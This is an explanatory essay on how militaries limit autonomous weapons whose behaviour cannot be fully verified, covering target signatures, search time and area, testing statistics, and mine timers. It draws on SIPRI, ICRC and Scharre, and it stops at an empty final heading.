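# Restricting where and how autonomous weapons operate when their behavior cannot be verified

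## Why militaries limit weapons they cannot fully test

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on warships as a last defense against anti-ship missiles. According to the US Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), it entered service in 1980 on the carrier USS Coral Sea and automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles and fast aircraft. The crew decides when to put the gun in automatic mode but does not trigger each burst. In that mode, it fires only at fast-moving objects approaching the ship.

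Militaries have used autonomous weapons for decades without proof that they behave correctly in every situation. Instead, commanders and designers restrict which objects a weapon may fire at, where, for how long, on what settings and in what surroundings. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes existing autonomous weapons as confined to "highly constrained tasks in narrow circumstances".

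The most widely cited definition, from the US Department of Defense, describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). To engage a target is to fire at it, and an engagement is one decision to fire at one object, together with the firing. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person watches and can stop, because they can fire without that person's approval. SIPRI and the ICRC use nearly the same definition. Boulanin and colleagues infer from it that, because the surroundings trigger the weapon, the person who switches it on does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where.

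Use of the term "autonomous weapons" still varies in borderline cases. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", yet he also counted more than 30 countries whose air and missile defenses have supervised autonomous modes. Those countries bought the modes because a salvo of rockets or missiles can arrive faster than people can approve shots one by one. Militaries accept such weapons for this reason, so requiring a person to approve each shot has not settled how to limit them.

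An operating envelope is the set of conditions (targets, area, time, settings, surroundings) in which commanders allow a system to act on its own. Verification means showing, by test or proof, that a system behaves as required across the situations it will encounter. The envelope determines those situations, so a narrower envelope leaves less to verify.

### Why testing falls short

One reason militaries cannot fully test an autonomous weapon is that it could face too many different situations. Suppose that forty yes-or-no facts affect how a weapon reacts, such as whether it is raining, whether a friendly aircraft is in range, and whether another radar is using the same frequency. These facts can combine in about a trillion ways, and a simulator that ran a thousand cases a second would need about 35 years to test them all. Real weapons face more than forty such facts, and many are matters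 of degree. Scharre quotes the US Air Force's chief scientist, whose office concluded in 2015 that autonomy software has "simply too many possible states" to test each one.

Software size compounds the problem. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even at the lowest of those rates, it would have about 2,000 errors, most presumably harmless but some not. He gives the example of the F-22's first Pacific deployment, when eight of the fighters crossed the international date line and their onboard computers shut down. The designers certainly knew about the date line, but testing had missed what the software would do there.

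*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper from a working group of the engineering society IEEE, describes the difficulty in terms of what designers do not know. Engineers usually verify a system against a model of its environment, and they cannot model a feature that nobody has thought of. By contrast, a factory controls everything an assembly-line robot will encounter, so engineers can predict all of its behavior. The paper therefore calls such a robot automated, not autonomous.

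In war, an enemy can break into a weapon's software, feed its sensors false data, or learn how it behaves and provoke it into doing something useful to the enemy. A test estimates a weapon's failure rate over a particular mix of situations, but an enemy who finds a situation in which the weapon fails will produce it repeatedly. The failure rate in battle may then be very different from the measured one. The US Department of Defense's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing that gives confidence that weapons will work against adversaries who adapt, but testers can only try the countermeasures they think of.

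Rare failures are also expensive to rule out, even where no one is trying to cause them. Let *p* be the chance that a weapon fails in one trial, and suppose that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence, the largest failure rate still compatible with the run is the one that makes this probability 5%:

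(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails.

Those trials must also resemble real use. Thirty thousand clean runs over an empty test range are weak evidence of how a weapon will behave in a crowded strait. Leahy and colleagues give a related example, a requirement that self-driving cars have less than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three million accident-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous driving for one car. A fleet shortens the calendar time, but they note that collecting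 the data on the road means fielding unverified systems for a long time in order to verify them.

Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. Scharre applies that rate to Patriot, the US Army's air-defense missile system. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, put the number of possible encounters between Patriot and friendly forces in the millions. At that rate, every million encounters would produce 100 cases of fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake. Expert judgment is a poor substitute for the missing data. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

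### How limits bound the harm

Scharre's fratricide example already contains the formula behind operating limits. He treats the risk of an accident as the risk in any one instance multiplied by the number of exposures. With the damage from each failure added, this becomes

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *h*

where *N* is exposure, the number of occasions on which the weapon meets something that it should not hit; *p* is the failure rate, the chance that it fires on such an occasion; and *h* is the harm per failure. Testing is an attempt to measure *p* and push it down. Limits work mainly on the other two factors. Because *p* cannot exceed 1, *N* × *h* is a ceiling on expected harm however badly the weapon performs, and a commander can lower that ceiling without knowing *p*.

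Militaries have usually done some testing, and they can combine the results with limits on a weapon's use to estimate the most wrongful engagements they should expect. For example, if a defensive weapon completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably no more than about 1 in 1,000. If the crew leaves it on all year beside a busy shipping lane and it meets 100,000 harmless objects, the expected number of wrongful engagements could be as high as about 100. If the crew switches it on only during attacks, after warning other traffic away, and it meets 50 harmless objects, the expected number is at most about 0.05. A modest test program can therefore justify using a weapon in narrow conditions while providing almost no support for using it broadly.

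Scharre's comparison of anti-radar weapons shows the two factors, exposure and harm per failure, separately. HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar emissions, flies for about four and a half minutes after a pilot launches it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area in search of a target and destroys itself in the strike), can stay up for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, one that mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more dangerous because of its greater exposure, with over thirty times as long, and a far wider area, in which to come across a friendly radar. Harm per failure would also grow if the seeker were on a reusable drone with several missiles, which Scharre describes as a hypothetical. A faulty Harpy hits at most one wrong target, while the drone could go on striking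 wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Magazine size is the crudest limit on that last factor. The Phalanx holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute at missiles and aircraft, so it runs out after about twenty seconds of continuous fire and the crew must reload it.

The formula can mislead in two cases. First, identical weapons run identical software, so they share any flaw. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way on the same day, as Scharre observes, but thousands of copies of a program may well do so. *h* therefore has to cover every copy in operation at the time. Second, some harm does not depend on the amount of ammunition. Even a weapon with a small magazine could start a war by firing a single shot at the wrong aircraft during a crisis.

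### What the reasoning assumes

Everything above assumes that someone or something enforces the limit. That assumption has long failed with landmines, which armies tried to contain with fences and warning signs. Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians, and states banned anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997.

Other things being equal, a limit is safest when it does not depend on the components whose failure it is meant to contain. The Phalanx cannot fire more rounds than it carries, even if its radar is wrong. But a rule that it should fire only at fast, approaching objects depends on the radar's measurements of speed and course, so an error in those measurements can both cause a wrongful shot and keep the rule from preventing it.

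The reasoning also assumes that commanders know the conditions inside the envelope and that those conditions will not change. In the example above, the figure of 50 harmless objects and the similarity between the test range and the sea were both estimates, and both become less reliable over time. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a house that enemy troops have been using. Once the troops leave, it is no longer a lawful target, but a weapon activated an hour earlier cannot take that into account. They consider the assumption far safer for objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, than for something like a bridge.

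### Three kinds of limits

SIPRI and the ICRC sort the limits into three kinds, in which the user controls the weapon, its surroundings, or its behavior while it runs. Most real arrangements combine them.

Controls on the weapon's parameters of use limit the type of target and the target profile, the measurable features (heat, weight, speed, radar emission) the weapon uses to identify a target. They also limit the area and duration of operation and the number and type of munitions, and they include fail-safe mechanisms that make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself when it leaves its boundaries or malfunctions. In the formula, limits on area and duration reduce exposure, limits on munitions reduce harm per failure, and a narrow target profile reduces the failure rate because fewer harmless things resemble the target.

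Controls on the environment of use limit what the weapon can encounter without changing the weapon itself. At sea and in the air, militaries declare exclusion zones and warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay out while the weapon is active. On land, they put up barriers. These measures directly reduce civilians' exposure to the weapon, but they are hard to sustain in populated areas.

The third kind is human supervision, which Boulanin and colleagues classify under "human–machine interaction". A supervisor seldom prevents the first wrongful engagement but can prevent later ones. How many depends on how quickly the supervisor notices the fault, understands it and acts. For a weapon that works in seconds, this may take longer than the whole engagement. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. They come to trust it too much, or too little if it has a record of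 false alarms. In an emergency, they often cannot regain an understanding of the situation in time. Boulanin and colleagues report a staffing rule from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one additional safety officer. Two armed drones with one payload each would need five people, which removes much of the saving in personnel that makes autonomy attractive.

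The authors argue that users would need to combine all three kinds of limit in every foreseeable scenario. They also write that a person directly supervises every existing autonomous weapon, but they count landmines, which no one can supervise, among the oldest examples. For mines, militaries have to rely on the first two kinds of limit alone.

### What verification still cannot do

Experts disagree about whether better technology will make such limits unnecessary. At the 2019 workshop behind the SIPRI and ICRC study, some saw the limits as a response to immature technology and thought engineers could relax them as weapons improve. Others argued that the law of war requires a person to judge each attack in its context, however capable the weapon. The first view depends on progress in verification, where considerable gaps remain.

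Leahy and colleagues report that engineers lack methods for distinguishing a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose internal model of that envelope is wrong. In the first case, the weapon might still detect the boundary and stop. In the second, its sensors and software detect nothing wrong, so a fail-safe that relies on them will not trigger.

In the paper's example, a monitoring program can detect that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as they should, but it cannot by itself determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid hazardous roads or stop altogether. Choosing the right fallback and verifying it is a separate problem. The options can be worse for a weapon than for a car, because a gun that shuts down during a missile attack leaves its ship exposed.

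Systems that learn after deployment add a further difficulty because they change after testers examine them. Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system should track how far its experience has weakened the original verification, warn its users, and perhaps one day rerun the tests on itself, though engineers would then have to verify the part that reruns them.

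## Limiting targets to radar emitters and other narrow signatures

The simplest thing for a commander to restrict is the target signature, meaning what can set the weapon off. Boulanin and colleagues call it the target profile. A military that cannot prove that its weapon distinguishes lawful from unlawful targets in general can choose a signature that very few unlawful targets have. The ICRC (2021) reported in a position paper that militaries generally aim autonomous weapons at projectiles, aircraft, warships, military radars and military vehicles. It knew of none in use against people, apart from landmines.

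### Why radars are the classic target

A radar sends out pulses of radio energy and times the echoes, so anyone with a suitable receiver can find it without transmitting anything. A pulse spreads out on its way to an aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. The pulse's strength at the aircraft therefore falls with the square of the distance, while the echo's strength at the radar falls with the fourth power. As a result, a small aircraft can often detect a radar well before the radar detects the aircraft.

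The pulses also reveal what kind of radar sent them. A simple pulsed radar must wait for the echo from its most distant target before it sends the next pulse, so a radar with range *R* can send at most *c*/(2*R*) pulses a second, where *c* is the speed of light. A radar that searches out to 300 km can send up to about 500 pulses a second, and one that tracks targets out to 30 km can send up to about 5,000. The frequency of the radio wave, the length of each pulse and how fast the beam sweeps narrow the possibilities further. Intelligence services record these patterns in libraries, and a weapon can compare the signals it receives with the recorded ones.

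Few civilian objects emit signals like those of air-defense radars. Buildings and people emit no radar pulses, and modern car radars work at far higher frequencies. The main exceptions are airports, ships and weather stations.

Militaries also had a strong reason to want such a weapon, because air-defense radars move and coordinates from the morning may be useless by the afternoon. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) traces the first loitering munitions to the 1980s and early 1990s, when designers wanted to "hit targets that you know are there, but not exactly where".

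### How the Harpy attacks a radar

The Israeli Harpy is the best-known weapon of this kind. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has sold variants to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, according to Bode and Watts. A brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". An attack goes roughly as follows:

1. Before launch, the military programs the munition with the radar signatures that it may attack and the area that it should search.
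2. The crew launches it from a canister on a truck or a ship, which can be far from the fighting.
3. It flies to the search area along a programmed route or by satellite navigation, and circles there.
4. Its seeker, a passive radio receiver, picks up emissions and measures their direction and frequency.
5. When an emission matches a stored signature, the munition turns toward the source and dives on it, at a shallow or steep angle. Nobody approves the strike.
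6. If the radar stops transmitting, the munition breaks off the attack and goes back to circling. If it runs out of fuel without finding a target, it destroys itself.

The last step comes from Weapons Parade, a hobbyist reference site, so it deserves less confidence than the rest. Bode and Watts add that outsiders cannot verify whether or when armies use the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

A person exercises judgment only in the first two steps, by deciding that a certain type of radar is worth attacking and that any such radar in a certain area may be attacked. After that, a match with the library takes the place of a pilot's decision about whether to hit a particular radar. IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no figures, and a count of destroyed radars would not show how often the munition had matched the wrong emitter.

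### Sound, heat and shape

The US Navy used the same principle underwater. Its Mk 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a mine moored above the seabed that held a homing torpedo. The database Military Periscope lists a "threat analyzer and acoustic signature library" among the mine's components. When the mine's passive sonar detected an enemy submarine, it released the torpedo, which followed the sound to its target. According to *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by the VP-4 Association, a group for a Navy patrol squadron, designers intended the mine to ignore surface ships and friendly submarines.

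CAPTOR selected targets by sound and attacked only those that were submerged. Merchant ships and fishing boats stay on the surface, so the depth condition excludes nearly all civilian traffic, whatever the sound library contains, as long as the weapon measures depth correctly. Scharre names the undersea environment as one where militaries could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully today, within limits of time and space, because civilians are absent.

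A submarine's sound does not reveal which country operates it. The Soviet Union sold Kilo-class submarines to Poland, India and Algeria, and Kilos sound much alike whichever navy operates them. Libraries of submarine sounds also become outdated. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described CAPTOR, a 1970s design meant for the submarines of that time, as "obsolescent". It left the Navy's inventory in 2001, according to Seapower's *Navy Is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare*, and in 2018 the Navy started work on Hammerhead, another moored torpedo.

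How much an outdated signature library matters depends on what the weapon does with a sound it does not recognize. If it attacks only listed signatures, it lets a new enemy submarine pass. If it attacks everything submerged except listed friendly signatures, it may attack a neutral submarine or a friendly one with a new propeller. Public descriptions of CAPTOR are consistent with either rule. The first rule is much safer for bystanders, but the second is more useful against an enemy who keeps building new submarines.

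On land, signatures are less distinctive. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), a survey by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reports that, landmines aside, designers first applied autonomous targeting mostly at sea and in the air. Sensor-fuzed submunitions are a later attempt to use it against tanks. A shell or bomb releases these small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each one fires only if its own sensor finds a target. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb from the 1990s, releases forty of them. In the original version, an infrared sensor detects engine heat. A later version added a laser that measures the height and outline of the object below.

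Heat is a weak signature, because a bus or a tractor with its engine running is also hot. Adding the outline rules out many civilian vehicles, since few have the profile of a tank. Neither feature reveals whether the tank is friendly, or whether its crew has abandoned it or is trying to surrender. Russia and Ukraine both operate the T-72 tank, so even a perfect detector of T-72s could not tell their armies apart. Much of the safety of these weapons therefore depends on the aircrew or gunners, who release them over places where they believe all the vehicles are the enemy's.

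The American Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small flying munition designed to search for vehicles and recognize them by shape, using a laser scanner. The program ran from 1990 to 2007. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), it was canceled, reportedly in part because the munition was to operate fully autonomously. The Harpy, also fully autonomous, stayed on the market. The clearer signature of its targets may be part of the reason, though SIPRI does not make that comparison and the two weapons came from different countries.

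### A signature does not identify a side

In all these weapons, the signature identifies a type of object. A radar pulse or a hot engine does not show whose object it is or what its owner is using it for, and the weapon's user needs to know both. An anti-radar seeker cannot use IFF, the radio system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, because the seeker receives signals but does not transmit them.

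On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery locked its radar onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Locking on means tracking one aircraft continuously, usually to guide a missile to it. The pilot fired a HARM, the anti-radar missile described earlier, which damaged the battery's radar but injured no one. Because the pilot decided to fire, this was not a case of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target.

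The pilot seems to have inferred which side the radar belonged to from how it behaved. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, says the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may have taken it for an Iraqi one. The Air Force also said he did not know it was a Patriot, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a commentary drawing on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the war. A Patriot had shot down a British jet the day before, and another F-16 pilot said that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis". Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, published the day after the incident, quotes a US Central Command spokesman as saying that everyone involved had "executed according to their training".

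Iraq's air defenses used mostly Soviet and French radars, so a munition whose library held only those signatures should have ignored a Patriot. A weapon with a short library can be better than a frightened person at telling enemy radars from friendly ones. That advantage disappears when both sides operate the same equipment, as Russia and Ukraine do with the S-300 air-defense system. It also shrinks if the military adds more signatures to the library, or if the weapon attacks any radar that behaves threateningly.

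### Switched-off radars, decoys and civil radars

Air-defense crews know that anti-radar weapons follow emissions, so they switch their radars off. This defeats the attack, but it also leaves the air defense blind while the munition stays overhead, which may be all the attacker wanted. It is a safe way for the weapon to fail if the weapon can strike only a target that is emitting.

When enemy crews switch off their radars, they also raise the share of the seeker's matches that are wrong. Suppose an area contains 4 enemy radars and 40 other emitters, and the seeker correctly matches 95% of the enemy radars and wrongly matches 1% of the others. With everything transmitting, the expected number of correct matches is 3.8 and of wrong ones 0.4, so about 90% of matches are right. Now suppose the enemy crews transmit only a twentieth of the time, while airports and ships keep their radars on for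 safety. At any given moment, the expected number of correct matches falls to 0.19 and the number of wrong ones is still 0.4, so about two matches in three are wrong even though the seeker has not changed.

Designers have added other sensors to deal with radars that go silent. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller munition that combines an anti-radar seeker with daylight and infrared cameras, so that it can strike "emitting and non-emitting targets". IAI also advertises automatic search and engagement of "stationary and moving targets of all types". Switching off a radar no longer protects it, but the weapon can also attack things that never emitted anything, so the limit that made the Harpy comparatively easy to justify is gone. According to ArmsNet, an unsigned reference site, users can either keep an operator in control or let the munition run fully autonomously.

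The Harop, an earlier relative with a camera, shows what an operator adds. Azerbaijan used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian targets, including artillery, air defenses, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. SIPRI reports that Azerbaijani forces apparently kept a person in control of the strikes. No signature would distinguish a bus of volunteers from a bus of commuters, so a person had to make that judgment, correctly or not.

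Decoys, which are transmitters that copy the signature of a real radar, are harder to deal with. The enemy is well placed to build them because it owns the original radar. A decoy in an empty field wastes a munition, but one on the roof of a clinic would bring the munition down on the clinic, because the signature would match perfectly. Making the signature narrower does not help much if the enemy can copy it exactly. The ICRC's 2025 legal paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that users must understand how a weapon reacts to spoofing before they activate it. It says that users who do not understand a weapon well enough to anticipate its effects would be firing blind, which the law prohibits as an indiscriminate attack.

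An anti-radar weapon could attack civil radars even without enemy deception. Airport surveillance radars work at about 2.8 GHz, and ships' navigation radars at about 3 and 9.4 GHz. ArmsNet cites a Chinese export company's claim that the ASN-301, a near copy of the Harpy, covers 2 to 16 GHz and can hold up to eight preset radar targets. The seeker can therefore receive signals from all of these civil radars. Only the preset list and the matching software prevent an attack on them, so the limit on targets depends on the same software whose errors it is supposed to contain.

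Some radars serve both civilians and the military. A country at war may feed data from its air-traffic radars into its air-defense network, and navies fit ordinary commercial navigation radars to warships. The signature is the same in either use, so better matching software cannot tell the two uses apart. If the military includes this type of radar in the weapon's target library, the weapon may attack airports and fishing boats that have nothing to do with the war. If the military leaves it out, the weapon will ignore even those radars that are helping to shoot down aircraft.

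### Objects that are military "by nature"

The ICRC has proposed excluding such objects. In a 2021 paper, it urged states to adopt rules on which targets autonomous weapons may attack, and suggested allowing only "military objectives by nature". The 2025 paper recommends a treaty that would restrict both the design and the use of autonomous weapons in this way.

Under the law of war, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC's examples are a hill, which can qualify by location, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, which can qualify by use, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, which can qualify by purpose. Objects that qualify by nature generally include weapons, military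 radars, tanks, fighter jets and warships.

The argument for the limit starts from the user's uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will strike. The surroundings trigger each strike, so the user has to judge at activation that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops, will be lawful. That is very hard for a civilian truck that the enemy has requisitioned to carry soldiers, because it is a target only while carrying them. It is harder still for objects that are targets because of their intended future use, since the user would have to know what the enemy intends. The law also presumes, in case of doubt, that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are civilian. The judgment is easier for a warship, because its contribution to the fighting varies much less.

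Military objects are also usually easier to recognize. In the ICRC's comparison, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that identifies a type of enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, but a weapon that targets utility trucks in military use could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

The main objection is that, under the same definition, even an object that is military by nature has to pass the second test, which depends on circumstances. A captured tank may belong to the attacker's side, an old one may stand in a museum, and destroying an abandoned air-defense radar may achieve nothing. The ICRC writes that whether an object qualifies is "context-dependent and time-bound". It claims only that the contribution of these objects is "less variable" and that aiming at them carries a lower risk. That seems right, since the rule excludes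 the objects whose status changes most often, but the status of the remaining objects still changes sometimes.

Armed forces could also object that the rule is too strict, because much of what they want to destroy, such as supply trucks, bridges and requisitioned houses, is not military by nature and would be off limits to autonomous weapons. They could still attack these targets with weapons that a person aims. The ICRC stresses that the restriction matches present practice and would work best if states agreed to it before they develop autonomous weapons for other targets. Some munitions search for "targets of all types", so states may not have much time left to agree.

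A military radar on the roof of an apartment block is still military by nature and has the same signature as one in a desert. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, and a seeker measures neither the harm nor the advantage. The ICRC accepts that the advantage can be larger than the value of one radar, so an army that sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defense system may weigh each strike in light of the whole attack. The expected harm still depends on who is near the radar when the munition arrives, which the user cannot know at launch. The ICRC therefore wants the target limit combined with limits on how long and how widely a weapon searches and how many strikes it can make, and it wants militaries to use such weapons only where civilians are absent.

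## Limiting search time and area in loitering munitions and mines

The longer and more widely a weapon searches, the more objects it will compare with its target signature, which determines what it may strike. A gun like the Phalanx is limited mostly by its mounting, because it can fire only at what comes within reach of its ship. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organization PAX, gives this as one reason why such defenses have raised fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer autonomous weapons. The gun's operators know roughly where it will fire and are close enough to notice when the surroundings change. The crew of a loitering munition may be a hundred kilometers from the area it searches, so they have to set limits of time and area before launch.

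### Setting the box and the clock

Planners typically enter the coordinates of a search box, a route to it, a time when the search must end, and what the munition does when that time comes. Kayser and Pletsch distinguish weapons that require new limits for each mission from weapons that offer a few preprogrammed modes. Setting new limits each time takes more work, but it makes the user think about which limits the mission needs.

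A loitering munition's navigation system keeps it inside the search area by comparing its computed position with the boundary and turning the munition back at the edge. A clock ends the search, and the flight ends when the fuel runs out, whatever the software does. The area boundary confines the munition most tightly, but it is also the easiest limit to break because the navigation system usually depends on satellite signals, which an enemy can disrupt. The clock needs only its own power supply, and the fuel limit needs no equipment to enforce it.

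When a search ends without a target, a reusable drone can fly home with its weapons, but an expendable munition can't. It can self-destruct, as the Harpy does, which causes an explosion wherever it is, or it can disarm itself and crash, which leaves a warhead on the ground for someone to find. Planners can reduce either risk by sending the munition to an empty area first, as long as it has enough fuel and still computes its position correctly.

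Some weapons search so briefly that they need no programmed limit. Each small warhead in the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the anti-tank bomb described earlier, has only a few seconds to find a vehicle below it, so the bomb is useless unless the aircrew know that tanks are there at that moment.

### How much ground a search covers

A sensor that sees a strip of ground of width *w*, on a munition that flies at speed *v* for a time *t*, covers an area

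*A* = *v* × *w* × *t*

Suppose that each square kilometer holds *d* look-alikes, meaning harmless objects that resemble the target, and that the weapon wrongly strikes a fraction *e* of those it meets. Then

expected wrong strikes = *A* × *d* × *e*

This is the earlier formula for expected harm, with *A* × *d* as the exposure and one strike as the harm per failure.

A hypothetical munition that flies at 120 km/h and scans a strip 1 km wide searches 120 square km in 60 minutes and 20 square km in 10 minutes. With 0.05 target look-alikes per square km, it encounters an average of 6 in the long search and 1 in the short one. If it wrongly strikes 2% of them, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.12 for the long search and 0.02 for the short one. Ten such munitions searching separate areas would make an expected 1.2 wrong strikes in an hour, or 0.2 in ten minutes.

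The calculation assumes that the munition always flies over new ground, but one confined to 20 square km for an hour covers the whole area about six times. If its errors come from the objects themselves, such as a tractor whose outline the sensor always misidentifies, the expected number stays at 0.02 despite the extra passes. If they come from temporary conditions, such as glare or electrical noise, each pass is a new chance for error, and the expected number rises back to almost 0.12. Limits on area and time restrict how many different objects the munition scans and how often it scans each one. Users seldom know which kind of error their weapon is prone to, so they have reason to set both limits.

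A shorter search also finds fewer real targets. If an enemy vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in the 120 square km, a ten-minute search has a one in six chance of passing over it. Wrong and right strikes then fall by the same factor, so the share of strikes that are wrong stays the same. That share falls only if planners put the smaller search area where the targets are, which requires recent information. The US Navy often lacked such information for one of its former weapons.

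### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The Navy kept the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in service from 1982 to 1994. The better-known land-attack Tomahawk follows a programmed route to a fixed target, but the anti-ship version searched for its target. A ship or submarine fired it over the horizon toward the suspected position of a Soviet warship. On arrival, it flew a search pattern, looked for the radar signature of a Soviet ship, and attacked if it found one, without anyone approving the final choice of target.

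The missile had to search because it could fly farther than the ship that launched it could see. A helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the enemy first, and the enemy kept moving while the missile was on its way. A ship at 30 knots covers about 28 km in half an hour, so by then it may be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square km around the point where it was sighted. After an hour, the circle has grown to about 9,700 square km, because its area rises with the square of the time. If the sea held one merchant ship per 1,000 square km, the missile's search area would contain two or three of them after half an hour and about ten after an hour.

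Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, has explained that commanders held it back because it could not reliably tell an enemy warship from a merchant vessel in its path. A wider search therefore meant a greater risk of sinking the wrong ship. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in anything less they were unlikely to get approval to fire. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire", and the Navy never fired one in combat.

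Another reason was that a ship carried few of these missiles, and one that found nothing in its search area was lost. McGrath said he would have wanted to know that a target was there before launching, even though the missile could search for one. The feature he most wanted in a future missile was a radio link, so that someone could send it updates in flight, which would shrink the area of uncertainty and let a commander call off the attack. His account is one officer's recollection, not the Navy's official reason for retiring the missile, but it fits the geometry of the search, because a search long enough to find a ship that had moved was also long enough to find several ships that had nothing to do with the war.

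### Mines and the limit on time

A pressure mine does not search for targets and is triggered only by what crosses the spot where it lies. If *r* harmless people or vehicles cross that spot each day and the mine stays active for *t* days, there are *r* × *t* chances for a mistake. A simple pressure mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, so the error rate per crossing is close to 1, and the designer can limit little except how long the mine stays active.

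Some naval mines can wait a long time and attack targets over a wide area. CAPTOR, a moored mine that released a homing torpedo, had a published range of 8,000 yards, or about 7.3 km. One mine therefore covered a circle of nearly 170 square km, more than the flying munition in the example searches in an hour.

For most of the history of mines, armies set no time limit on them. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million landmines were estimated to remain in the ground in 68 countries. States then wrote time limits into Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons thought to cause excessive injury or to strike indiscriminately. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' official status record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

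A paper that the US government gave to the treaty's expert group, the United States' *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), explains the available mechanisms by comparing them to household objects:

- A self-destruct mechanism works like an alarm clock and blows the mine up at a preset time.
- A self-neutralizing mechanism works like the timer on a microwave oven and switches the mine off without an explosion.
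- Self-deactivation works like a flashlight left on. The mine needs its battery to function, and the battery runs out.

Self-destruction and self-neutralization are active mechanisms, so a mine stays lethal if they fail. Self-deactivation needs no such mechanism because the mine stops working when its battery runs out, and a bad battery only makes it safe sooner. But nobody knows exactly when the battery will die, so an army cannot plan to cross the minefield on a given morning.

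*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to have both self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Under its technical annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The self-deactivation feature is a backup that must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. If 100 of 1,000 activated mines fail to self-destruct, the backup must therefore disable at least 99 of them.

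Other mines face weaker rules. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines do not need these timers if they are in a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor, and if the army clears them before it leaves. These duties lapse if the army loses the area to an enemy attack, which is when the fence and guards are most likely to disappear. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the treaty requires self-destruction or self-neutralization, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no failure rate. It does not cover anti-ship mines.

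The US paper measures the benefit in mine-years, the number of mines multiplied by the years for which they stay active. It claims that the treaty's standard cuts this by 99.6%. The figure is easy to check. Suppose that 90% of mines last the full 30 days and the other 10% last the full 120. The average life is

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 120 = 39 days

Mine-years fall by 99.6% if the mine would otherwise have stayed active for about 27 years, which is plausible for a mine without a timer. But mine-years count a day beside a busy road the same as a day in an empty desert. Thirty days is also a long time for people who live next to a minefield.

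### How often the timers fail

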